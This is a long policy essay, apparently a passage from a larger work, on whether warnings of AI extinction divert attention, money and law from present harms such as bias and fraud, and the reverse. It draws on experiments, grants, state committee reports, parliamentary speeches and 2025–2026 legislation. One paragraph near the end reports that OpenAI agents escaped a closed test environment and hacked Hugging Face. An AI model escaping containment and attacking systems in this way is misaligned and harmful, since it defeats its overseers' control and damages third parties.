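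Sponsors have also acted without waiting for public attention. Before 1995, federal money for local mitigation went mainly to places that had just had a disaster. Under Witt, FEMA began to offer it to communities where no recent disaster had drawn attention to prevention. The decision to end Project Impact likewise followed a change of government, not a fall in public concern about earthquakes.

Brexit and immigration are less useful for this test because politicians had campaigned on them for years and helped to make them prominent. Sponsorship and salience can strengthen each other, and it may be impossible to say which came first.

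The timing of the ICE transfers suggests that the department's leaders were not following public attention. In July 2025, floods in central Texas killed more than 100 people and dominated the national news. Leaders responding to that attention would have had strong reason to add staff to FEMA that summer, but the department began moving FEMA staff to ICE the next month.

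## Does talk of AI extinction crowd out present harms?

After September 11, officials in Alabama still thought hurricanes were much more likely than attacks, but federal funding rules required them to rehearse for terrorism. Some researchers fear a similar effect in AI policy, with warnings about human extinction drawing attention and money away from present AI harms such as bias, fraud, job loss and injury to children. The best test of this claim so far concerns public opinion, but most of the shift toward terrorism in the United States happened elsewhere.

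Human extinction from AI became a mainstream political subject in spring 2023. In May the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn that AI might learn to destroy humanity. At the end of the month leading AI scientists and company heads, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

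### The critics' claim

Within days of Hinton's resignation, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, called his warnings a distraction from "what's real on the ground" in a Fast Company interview, *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She had organised Google employees against a contract to build machine vision for military drones, and says the company pushed her out in 2019, though Google says she chose to leave. Her main concern in the interview was that a handful of corporations control AI and decide whom it serves. A few weeks later, she told the news site Context that researchers had been carefully documenting the existing harms for years.

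Whittaker also objected to how people used the word "existential". Google had fired the researcher Timnit Gebru in 2020 after she refused to withdraw a paper on AI's harms to marginalised people, and Hinton told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his. In a Slate interview excerpted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, Whittaker answered that AI already threatens the existence of many low-wage workers, disabled people and others. Waiting for a threat that includes the most privileged people, she said, implies that the earlier victims don't matter. Her complaint is about justice as well as attention, and it could be right even if extinction warnings left present victims no worse off.

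Other critics said more directly that talk of extinction diverts attention. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, said in June 2023 that a "sci-fi narrative" was distracting people from tractable problems they could start on immediately. Joy Buolamwini, known for documenting racial bias in facial recognition, argued that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". An editorial in the journal Nature, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editorial also argued that doomsday talk encourages an international race to build AI and lets a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate.

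In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) describe a "visibility gap" between real-world consequences and speculative risks. They reviewed 167 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and sorted the risks and harms to individuals, society and the natural world into 14 categories. A large share of the papers discussed bias and discrimination.

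The review shows that researchers had documented or anticipated a wide range of harms by 2023. As evidence that policymakers were focused elsewhere, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues cite Britain's AI Safety Summit and a G7 process on AI, but they did not measure how much time or money any government gave to each kind of risk. The papers they reviewed came mostly from a search that ended in July 2023, and many had not been peer reviewed. That matters little for identifying researchers' concerns, but it makes the review a poor guide to how serious each harm is.

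### Attention, money, rules and excuses

The simplest explanation of how extinction talk might do damage is that attention is limited. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that people and institutions can attend to only so much, and that they take cues from each other about what matters. A newspaper with one technology reporter cannot cover a summit on extinction and a faulty welfare algorithm on the same day. But it could hire a second reporter because AI has become a big story, or give the summit space that would have gone to smartphones. If attention is limited, attention to extinction must displace attention to something else, but not necessarily to another AI harm.

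The second way talk of extinction could crowd out present harms is through funding. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp note that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research. They trace such priorities to longtermism, which they define as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions. Its supporters often compare causes by multiplying how bad an outcome would be by how likely it is.

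If AI has a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected toll is 80 million deaths. If the calculation also counts a trillion people who would otherwise be born later, the expected loss is more than 10 billion lives, and even a one in a million chance of extinction gives an expected loss of about a million. Few present harms are that large. Müller and Spielkamp conclude that work on present and future risks could in theory be complementary, but not when one side uses a method that will always rank extinction first.

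Their objection applies to funders who use this method and count future people. It applies less to someone who simply thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a few decades, since that would be alarming on almost any moral view. A careful funder would also ask how much an extra dollar reduces the risk. If nobody knows how to spend more money usefully on preventing extinction, the size of the possible loss is not enough reason to spend more on it.

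O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that money and prestige draw young researchers to study superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, instead of present harms. This is plausible, and it resembles local health departments' hiring of bioterrorism specialists after 2001. But O'Sullivan doesn't give a count of researchers who changed subjects.

The critics' third concern is regulation that applies mainly to future systems. Sarah Myers West, the managing director of the AI Now Institute, says in the institute's *What Normal Americans, Not AI Companies, Want for AI* that OpenAI calls for rules on artificial general intelligence, or on models above a certain threshold, which leaves out everything it already sells. O'Sullivan makes a similar complaint about President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which mentioned discrimination and labour but placed its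 strongest duties on developers of the largest models. American preparedness policy was similarly split between its all-hazards goal and its terrorism grants.

Finally, companies may find distant risks convenient. In *AI Isn’t Omnipotent. It’s Janky*, the AI Now Institute's Amba Kak says that regulation today is what really scares the companies. Müller and Spielkamp explain that a company might prefer to discuss superintelligence because it keeps its profits if AI remains controllable, and profits no longer matter if AI kills everyone. Unlike either outcome, a rule against biased hiring software might cost the company money this year.

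Present harms can be crowded out without any talk of extinction. Burrell (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future*, draws on a 2010 book by Paul Dourish and Genevieve Bell about technologists' fixation on a future "just around the corner". Dourish and Bell were writing about sensors and mobile devices that promised an easier life, and they argued that this fixation distracted from the present and excused technologists from responsibility for it. If promises of a wonderful future can draw attention away from present harms, then persuading people to stop discussing extinction might not bring those harms any more attention.

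### An experiment with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

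Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read five about AI's immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the results.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, on a scale from 1 to 5. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up likelihood with severity, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened, both on scales from 1 to 10. The third experiment included all three questions.

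The table shows the average effect of the extinction headlines. A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect that large. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few will look significant by chance, so the table gives p-values adjusted for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
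| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
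| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not make them think it was less capable of causing immediate harm. In the first experiment, the headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm too. In the third, participants rated immediate risks well above existential ones for capability and likelihood, and about the same for impact, whichever headlines they had read.

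One result supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower, with an adjusted p-value just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The effect did not reappear in the larger third experiment. A rough calculation from that experiment's unadjusted p-value gives a plausible range of about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall of 0.42 is unlikely among American participants. The third experiment had no British participants, so the fall may still have been real in Britain.

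The result is good evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines make people worry less about bias or job losses. It agrees with most findings on climate change and COVID-19, which support a finite pool of attention more than a finite pool of worry. But participants read five headlines once, and years of coverage might have a different effect.

Rating each risk separately also let participants express high concern about all of them. Someone can give both extinction and fraud a 9 out of 10, but a legislature with limited time has to choose. A ranking would be a harder test, because one risk can only move up if another moves down. Hoes and Gilardi did collect rankings in the first two experiments, but they tested the distraction claim with the separate ratings. Hoes drew a suitably limited conclusion in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic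 Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

Internet searches give some idea of whether people acted on these attitudes. Searches for most present harms rose after spring 2023. They should have fallen if extinction warnings had pushed those harms out of public view. Compared with the months between ChatGPT's launch and the wave of extinction coverage, Google searches for "AI ethics" rose by 1.0 standard deviation, a measure of how much interest normally varies, and searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by 0.5. Interest in Whittaker, Raji and Buolamwini also increased, though searches for autonomous weapons fell by 0.5.

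General excitement about AI could have raised all of these searches and hidden a real distraction effect. The evidence Swoboda and colleagues cite includes a statistical model that tries to remove this influence. For ten of the 14 search topics in the model, the effect of interest in extinction was indistinguishable from zero. The effect was positive for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, and for the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of extinction talk. It was negative for copyright (−0.3 standard deviations) and "AI ethics" (−0.1).

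The model assumes that no other hidden factor affects both kinds of search, which is probably false. A single news event could easily raise interest in extinction and in Bender on the same day. Searches for copyright are also a poor measure, because most people who make them aren't thinking about AI. The searches are evidence against a large distraction effect but could easily miss a small one.

Critics of extinction talk also gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the coverage as before it. Whittaker, Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan all had sudden jumps around that time. Some of the new followers may have come for the argument about extinction, so the gains don't necessarily show more interest in present harms. A critic who gives ten interviews about why Hinton is wrong might draw no attention to harms from welfare algorithms.

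Grants are better evidence, because organisations need money to investigate harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League about $114,000 a year under a 2021 grant and about $443,000 a year under an August 2023 grant. Over the same period, Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, though they did not say over how many years.

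These organisations evidently did not suffer absolute displacement in 2023. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some decisions may have been made before the extinction coverage. A few well-known recipients may also not be typical.

The grants also don't rule out relative displacement. Open Philanthropy's $336 million is a single total from a 2023 count, so it cannot show whether spending on catastrophic risk was growing faster than spending on present harms, or whether any of the money would otherwise have gone to groups like Buolamwini's.

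The evidence on media coverage has the same gap. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues say that English-language media amplified catastrophic risks throughout 2023, and Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines that found alarmist coverage often had existential themes. Neither paper reports whether articles about bias or fraud became less common. Total AI coverage probably grew enormously after ChatGPT, so stories about present harms could have increased in number even if they became a smaller share of it.

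Environmental policy allows a comparison over a longer period. Climate change and air pollution both come largely from burning fuel. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, yet climate change gets more attention at international summits. Rich countries mostly reduced air pollution before they took up climate change, and exposure to outdoor pollution there kept falling over the past decade, while in poorer countries it stayed about as high as before. This fits the view that two related problems can both get attention, but pollution in rich countries might have fallen faster without the focus on climate.

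### Testing the argument premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues turn the critics' claim into a formal argument with two premises. The first is that discussion of existential risk increases hype and investment, gives technology executives more influence, prompts companies to talk about future risks instead of present ones, and leads to legislation aimed at future AI. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether discussion of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

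Investment in generative AI rose to $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 level, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have both attracted investors and alarmed researchers. More investment might also pay for work on both extinction risk and present harms.

They give a similar answer about executives, who had money and political access long before anyone asked them about extinction. They add that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products. This is a fair point against the idea that AI companies invented extinction risk as a marketing trick. But critics claim that companies emphasise a future danger to play down a present one, and a company can do both.

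Swoboda and colleagues point out that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. They also argue that scaring people about extinction would be a risky way for companies to avoid regulation, because frightened politicians may regulate more. The first argument is weaker because Google had an obvious commercial reason to withdraw an embarrassing feature, and doing so did not commit it to supporting any law.

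They note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and that Biden's executive order covered bias and fraud. This is a small sample, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that politicians had stopped paying attention to present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, but accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, a developer worried about bias may spend money removing prejudiced text from its training data, which a developer worried about an AI takeover may consider useless. Their conclusion deserves some caution because one of the seven researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development over such dangers, and much of their evidence is from 2023. They also mainly show that the critics have not proved their case, which is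 weaker than showing that no crowding out occurred.

### Do worries about AI reinforce each other?

Some defenders of extinction warnings go further and argue that the two concerns reinforce each other, because learning that a technology is dangerous in one way rarely makes people trust it more in others. A parent who hears that a chatbot might help someone build a weapon is unlikely to feel more relaxed about letting a child talk to it. Concern about immediate harms rose slightly in the first headline experiment, which fits this argument, though the later experiments did not clearly confirm the rise.

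The policies may overlap too. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that solving AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats. For example, a law that lets independent experts audit a model could help them find both racial bias and an ability to assist with biological weapons. In emergency management this would count as dual use.

American experience with dual use suggests some caution here, because a county could spend its whole grant on chemical suits under an all-hazards heading. "AI auditing" is similarly broad. An auditor looking for bias needs data on the people a system has judged, such as rejected job applicants, while an auditor looking for weapons risks needs biologists and secure facilities. If a government pays only for weapons audits, the job applicants gain little from the shared heading.

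Even people who expect concern about extinction and concern about present harms to reinforce each other accept that a fixed budget forces a choice, but they argue that most of the debate isn't about dividing one. This was largely true of public attention in 2023, when interest in AI was growing quickly, but it is less true of a regulator whose staff numbers have not changed in years.

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Narayanan asked whether extinction from AI was as pressing as the war in Ukraine or climate change. They argued that industry leaders should shut down their data centres if they believed that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. After Hoes and Gilardi published their results, Narayanan said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his view more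 than a year earlier.

Narayanan distinguished between distraction in individual opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, and distraction in the coalitions that influence policy. He thought that campaigners on extinction and campaigners on present harms had often benefited from each other's work, despite being unwilling to cooperate. Narayanan is a former critic who changed his mind, which gives his view some weight, but his point about coalitions is a political judgement that nobody has tested as carefully as the point about individual opinions.

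### Crowding out inside institutions

American emergency management shows why stable public concern is weak evidence of what institutions do. Most of the grant money still went to terrorism preparedness after public fear of attacks had faded, and nurses in Seattle spent time in smallpox meetings even though officials there still worried about tuberculosis.

Something similar could happen in AI research without any change in opinion. In a hypothetical university centre, ten researchers study how algorithms affect welfare claimants. A donor offers a large grant for work on catastrophic risk, and the centre hires two specialists. It cannot find a third, so two of the original researchers each spend half their time on the new project. The centre's budget has grown and everyone there cares about welfare claimants as much as before, but a tenth of the work on them has stopped.

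The critics' better evidence is about institutions of this kind. Müller and Spielkamp report that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators chosen to lead the Senate's work on AI policy. A funder concerned with catastrophic risk therefore gained access to an important office, but the example doesn't show that the office neglected fraud or bias as a result. The extra staff member may simply have let it do more work on AI.

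Crowding out is easier to detect where staff or funding is fixed. If a consumer protection agency receives new duties on catastrophic AI risk but no new employees, researchers could check its investigators' time sheets to see whether they spent fewer hours on fraud cases. Grant rules can also crowd out work on present harms. A foundation that funds audits only for catastrophic risks could exclude someone investigating a biased hiring system, much as the terrorism grants excluded flood boats in New Orleans.

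## Do everyday AI harms crowd out catastrophic risk in government?

Many people who work on catastrophic AI risk fear that everyday harms will usually win when they compete with it for a government's time, the opposite of what critics of extinction talk fear. They can fear this without thinking that fraud or bias is trivial. Everyday harms have an advantage because, unlike extinction, they have already affected people who can testify at a hearing, such as parents whose child came to harm after using a chatbot.

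Dilution could happen without any official deciding to neglect catastrophic risk. An office that tests whether AI can help build a biological weapon might take on deepfakes and hiring bias without getting more staff. A legislature might pass a popular law on children's chatbots, tell voters it has dealt with AI, and move on to other issues. A government might also broaden the term "AI safety" so much that it could truthfully report spending more on safety while doing less to prevent a catastrophe. The switch from anthrax planning to smallpox clinics was hard to see in bioterrorism budgets for much the same reason.

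Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, came close to complaining that everyday harms crowd out catastrophic risk in February 2025, when he called an international AI summit in Paris a missed opportunity. The summit's agenda had grown to include culture, work and AI in the public interest. But Amodei wanted more urgency about economic disruption as well as weapons, so he was not simply asking governments to drop everyday subjects.

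Some allies of safety advocates think the fear of diluting the focus on catastrophic risk hinders regulation. Hauser (2026) argues in *Taking AI Safety Seriously* that safety advocates who really believe in catastrophic risk should compromise on some of their preferred policies to prevent it. On this view, getting any rules at all may require a broad coalition.

### What 18 state committees wrote about

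The best evidence that everyday AI harms crowd out catastrophic risk comes from American states, 31 of which had set up committees to study AI. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) read the reports of the 18 committees that had published one. They compared these with the AI Risk Repository, a database that sorts more than 700 risks from 65 research documents into 24 categories. They counted a risk if a report mentioned it, however briefly.

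The table gives the share of documents that mention each of nine risks.

| Risk | Research documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% |
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 40% | 44% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
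| Systems that work less well for some groups | 17% | 50% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 16% |
| Systems that are incapable or unreliable | 56% | 22% |

The study's text gives 13 percent for cyberattacks and weapons, but no whole number of reports out of 18 comes to 13 percent. Three reports would be about 17 percent, so the table's figure is probably correct.

With only 18 reports, some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. But chance is very unlikely to explain why no report mentions AI pursuing its own goals. If the committees had mentioned this as often as researchers did, the probability of finding no mention would be less than 1 in 100,000.

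The reports therefore show neglect of catastrophic risk, but it is less clear that everyday harms caused that neglect. Committees also said little about environmental harm and unreliable systems, which are everyday problems. They discussed AI's potential benefits most fully. Migineishvili and colleagues gave each report up to two points for how thoroughly it covered the benefits of AI in a given sector, and up to two for the risks. For government services, the reports scored 30 out of a possible 36 for benefits and 21 out of 36 for risks. For agriculture, the committees described benefits but no risks.

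Eleven of the 18 committees had economic growth as an explicit aim. Industry was also well represented among the people they consulted. In New Jersey, for example, 19 of the committee's 35 outside participants came from industry and three from civic groups. If anything pushed catastrophic risk out of these reports, it was more likely enthusiasm for AI than concern about fraud.

The comparison is also a little unfair to the committees. Researchers chose the repository's documents because those documents classify AI risks, and a document written to list risks will list more of them than a report on how Indiana's agencies might use AI. A state committee has good reason to ask whether a benefits chatbot leaks personal data, a problem the state can fix by changing a contract. It may have assumed that runaway AI was the federal government's responsibility.

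A single set of reports also cannot show that everyday harms displaced catastrophic risk, because catastrophic risk may never have been on these committees' agendas. The reports are a poor guide to later law, too. The 18 include California's 2023 report, and two years later the state passed a law aimed specifically at catastrophic risk.

### Jobs in 33 parliaments

Job loss is the everyday AI harm with the widest political appeal, so it is a good candidate for crowding out other concerns about AI. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A multilingual search for terms related to AI and automation found 19,411 speeches, and a language model identified 5,317 of these that linked AI to work. On a test set of 538 speeches, its relevance judgments matched the lead human coder's 97.8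 percent of the time.

Between 2023 and early 2026, AI's share of all speeches rose from 1.06 percent to 1.70 percent, and the share of AI speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0 percent to 33.8 percent. Multiplying these figures gives a rough test of whether work displaced other AI subjects. Speeches about AI and work tripled from about 0.19 percent of all speeches to 0.57 percent, while other AI speeches grew from about 0.87 percent to 1.13 percent. Other subjects therefore made up a smaller share of AI speeches but a larger share of all speeches.

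Chueri and Törnberg did not measure catastrophic risk separately, so its share could still have fallen within that growing remainder, which also covers deepfakes, defence, schools and all other topics. They also studied speeches in full sittings, mostly of lower houses, whereas members often do their detailed work on a bill in committee.

Even on jobs, parliamentarians talked mainly about promoting AI. Of the responses they proposed, 55.2 percent concerned investment and adoption, 21.8 percent regulation or restriction, 20.6 percent training and 2.3 percent compensation for people who lose out. When they discussed regulation, the largest topic was copyright and the protection of creative workers and the media, at 36.1 percent. Algorithmic monitoring and management of workers came last, at 13.0 percent. Evidently, an everyday harm does not lead to demands for regulation just because many people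 face it. Musicians and publishers already had organisations to speak for them, which may help explain why copyright got the most attention.

### Laws on chatbots and laws on catastrophes

California dealt with both kinds of risk in the same autumn. On September 29, 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which covers the developers of the most advanced AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must publish their plans for managing such risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, the all-hazards agency that coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires.

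Two weeks later Newsom signed SB 243, a law that requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to regularly remind children that they are talking to a machine. On the same day he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many of these chatbots away from children, so child-safety campaigners did not get everything they wanted either.

New York followed a similar course. Its rules on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025, and the next month Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Passing a law about children's chatbots did not keep either state's legislature from acting on catastrophic risk. Legislatures face less of a trade-off than agencies do, because they can pass two bills in a session without having to divide a fixed budget between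 them.

Laws on everyday harms are much more numerous, however. Migineishvili and colleagues cite a count in which state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024. All of these came before SB 53 and RAISE, and many deal with deepfakes.

Concern about everyday uses of AI also played some part in weakening California's law. In 2024 Newsom vetoed an earlier, stricter bill on advanced models, objecting, among other things, that it singled out the largest models without considering whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. That is close to the crowding out that some people fear. But technology companies and investors had fought the bill hard for other reasons, and their opposition alone might well have been enough to defeat it.

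Congress acted on an everyday harm first. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for it. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan on advanced AI models, had not become law by the November 2026 election.

Child-safety laws also had more protection from deregulation. In a December 2025 order, President Trump told officials to propose a federal law that would override many state AI laws but leave child-safety rules alone. Laws like SB 53 got no such exemption. The administration wanted to remove obstacles to the industry and wasn't particularly trying to shift effort from catastrophic risks to child safety. Still, the order suggests that child-safety laws are easier to defend when a government deregulates.

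### Institutes and summits

Executive branches took up catastrophic risk earlier than most legislatures. In November 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute that month to test advanced models.

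Both institutes later dropped "safety" from their names. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed the British one the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. That June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and instructed it to look at demonstrable risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons.

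The British change is nearly the reverse of dilution, because the institute dropped an everyday harm and kept the catastrophic ones. It also kept fraud and child abuse, everyday harms that police and security officials already regard as their business. The main distinction seems to have been whether a harm counted as a security matter. An AI-designed virus clearly does, but a system that slowly escapes its developers' control is harder to classify. The emphasis on "demonstrable" risks in the American instructions could exclude such a loss of control, since nobody can demonstrate it in advance.

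Catastrophic risk did lose its central place at the AI summits. The Seoul summit in May 2024 added innovation and inclusion to the agenda alongside safety, though 16 companies made safety commitments there. Emmanuel Macron's government named the February 2025 summit in Paris the AI Action Summit. US Vice President JD Vance said there that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The February 2026 summit in New Delhi was called the AI Impact Summit, and safe and trusted AI was one of its seven themes.

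At the AI summits, catastrophic risk gave way to investment, adoption and access to AI, not to everyday harms such as bias and fraud. France wanted to attract AI companies, and India wanted AI to help its development. A summit is also unusually easy to redirect, because each host writes the agenda and has no statute to amend.

The table lists the sponsors.

| Case | Main sponsors | Outcome for catastrophic risk |
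|---|---|---|
| California, 2025 | Scott Wiener in the state senate, then Newsom | A disclosure law, two weeks before a chatbot law |
| New York, 2025 | Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes in the legislature, then Hochul | A similar law, a month after chatbot rules took effect |
| Federal deepfake law, 2025 | Members of both parties and Melania Trump | Not covered |
| British institute | Sunak, then Kyle | Kept under the name of security, while bias work went |
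| American institute | The Biden administration, then Lutnick | Narrowed to demonstrable security risks |
| Summits | The host governments | Lost its central place to growth and adoption |

The evidence is mixed on whether executives favour catastrophic risk and legislatures favour everyday harms. Executives have some advantages in addressing catastrophic risk because they employ security specialists, receive secret intelligence and can create an institute without waiting for a vote. But a later minister can rename that institute without a vote, while repealing SB 53 would take another act of the legislature. Chueri and Törnberg also found that governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity, after adjusting for party family, country and year. Several of the 18 state committees worked for governors, and their reports contained no more about AI pursuing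 its own goals than the other committees' reports did.

Legislatures have also looked beyond everyday harms. A US Senate subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. One was on journalism and another on election deepfakes, but most of the others were about general rules for AI. Leach (2026) found in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* that the 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, so the senators heard about both kinds of risk mostly from people with a stake in the outcome.

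### The 2026 midterms

AI first became a prominent national subject in American elections in November 2026, and the debate was mostly about everyday harms. *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026) found that voters in Pennsylvania were angry about data centres, rising electricity costs and the threat to jobs. Children's use of chatbots was also a common theme. Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all promised to be tough on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Opponents of data centres also won 40 of 41 local ballot contests.

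It is unclear how much AI affected votes. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes a Republican pollster who found that AI came last among the issues driving people's votes, at 1 percent. But *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. The two results may be compatible if the first poll asked for the main reason and the second let people choose several. For example, a voter worried mainly about the cost of living could also blame a data centre for part of their electricity bill. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that living costs ranked well ahead of AI in one survey, while in another 72 percent opposed a data centre in their own community.

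Some campaigners concerned with catastrophic risk welcome political attention to everyday AI harms. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The think tank argues that anger about everyday harms creates "policy demand", which governments can meet with measures against larger risks as well.

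The test supports the first half of that argument much better than the second. A legislator can satisfy parents who campaign for safer chatbots without regulating the most advanced models. Terrorism grants had a similar problem in reverse, since the money did not make the sheriffs who welcomed it better prepared for floods.

The new Congress will be a better test, with Democrats controlling both houses. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. If it does and the president signs the bill, voters angry about electricity bills will have helped to produce a law on catastrophic risk. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) says that voters backed guardrails on AI and that Democrats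 cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them.

Work on everyday harms could also delay action on catastrophic risk. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) describes one group of Democrats who want to begin with "low hanging fruit", such as limits on addictive features aimed at children and the disclosure rules that California and New York already have. Another group wants independent audits of advanced models and tighter controls on chip exports. If the first group's bill passes quickly and the leadership then turns to health care, the audits could wait for years.

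Security failures, by contrast, are drawing political attention toward catastrophic risk. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar soon afterwards announced plans for a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI and to pause advanced research until the country had strict safety rules. Irwin and colleagues expect congressional investigations into how AI companies responded to recent hacking incidents.

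Sanders and Casar first took up AI because of its everyday harms. Sanders published a report in October 2025 on the jobs that AI might eliminate, and later proposed a moratorium on new data centres. Casar proposed a bill to protect workers only a month before the superintelligence announcement. For these two, concern about jobs did not crowd out concern about catastrophe, and may have helped lead to it. However, their joint bill was only a plan, and two politicians on the left of their party are not a representative sample of Congress.

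### How far September 11 is a guide

Terrorism gained priority after the September 11 attacks, but no AI extinction event has occurred. Such an event could not serve as a warning, because nobody would be left to legislate. Smaller incidents would have to serve as warnings instead, and the attack on Hugging Face killed no one. AI policy today may be closer to emergency management in the 1990s, when FEMA concentrated on floods and storms and neglected terrorism. Dilution is therefore more likely than the record after 2001 suggests, at least until an AI disaster happens. It is not certain, since Congress paid for pandemic preparations in 2005 before anyone in the United States had died of bird flu.

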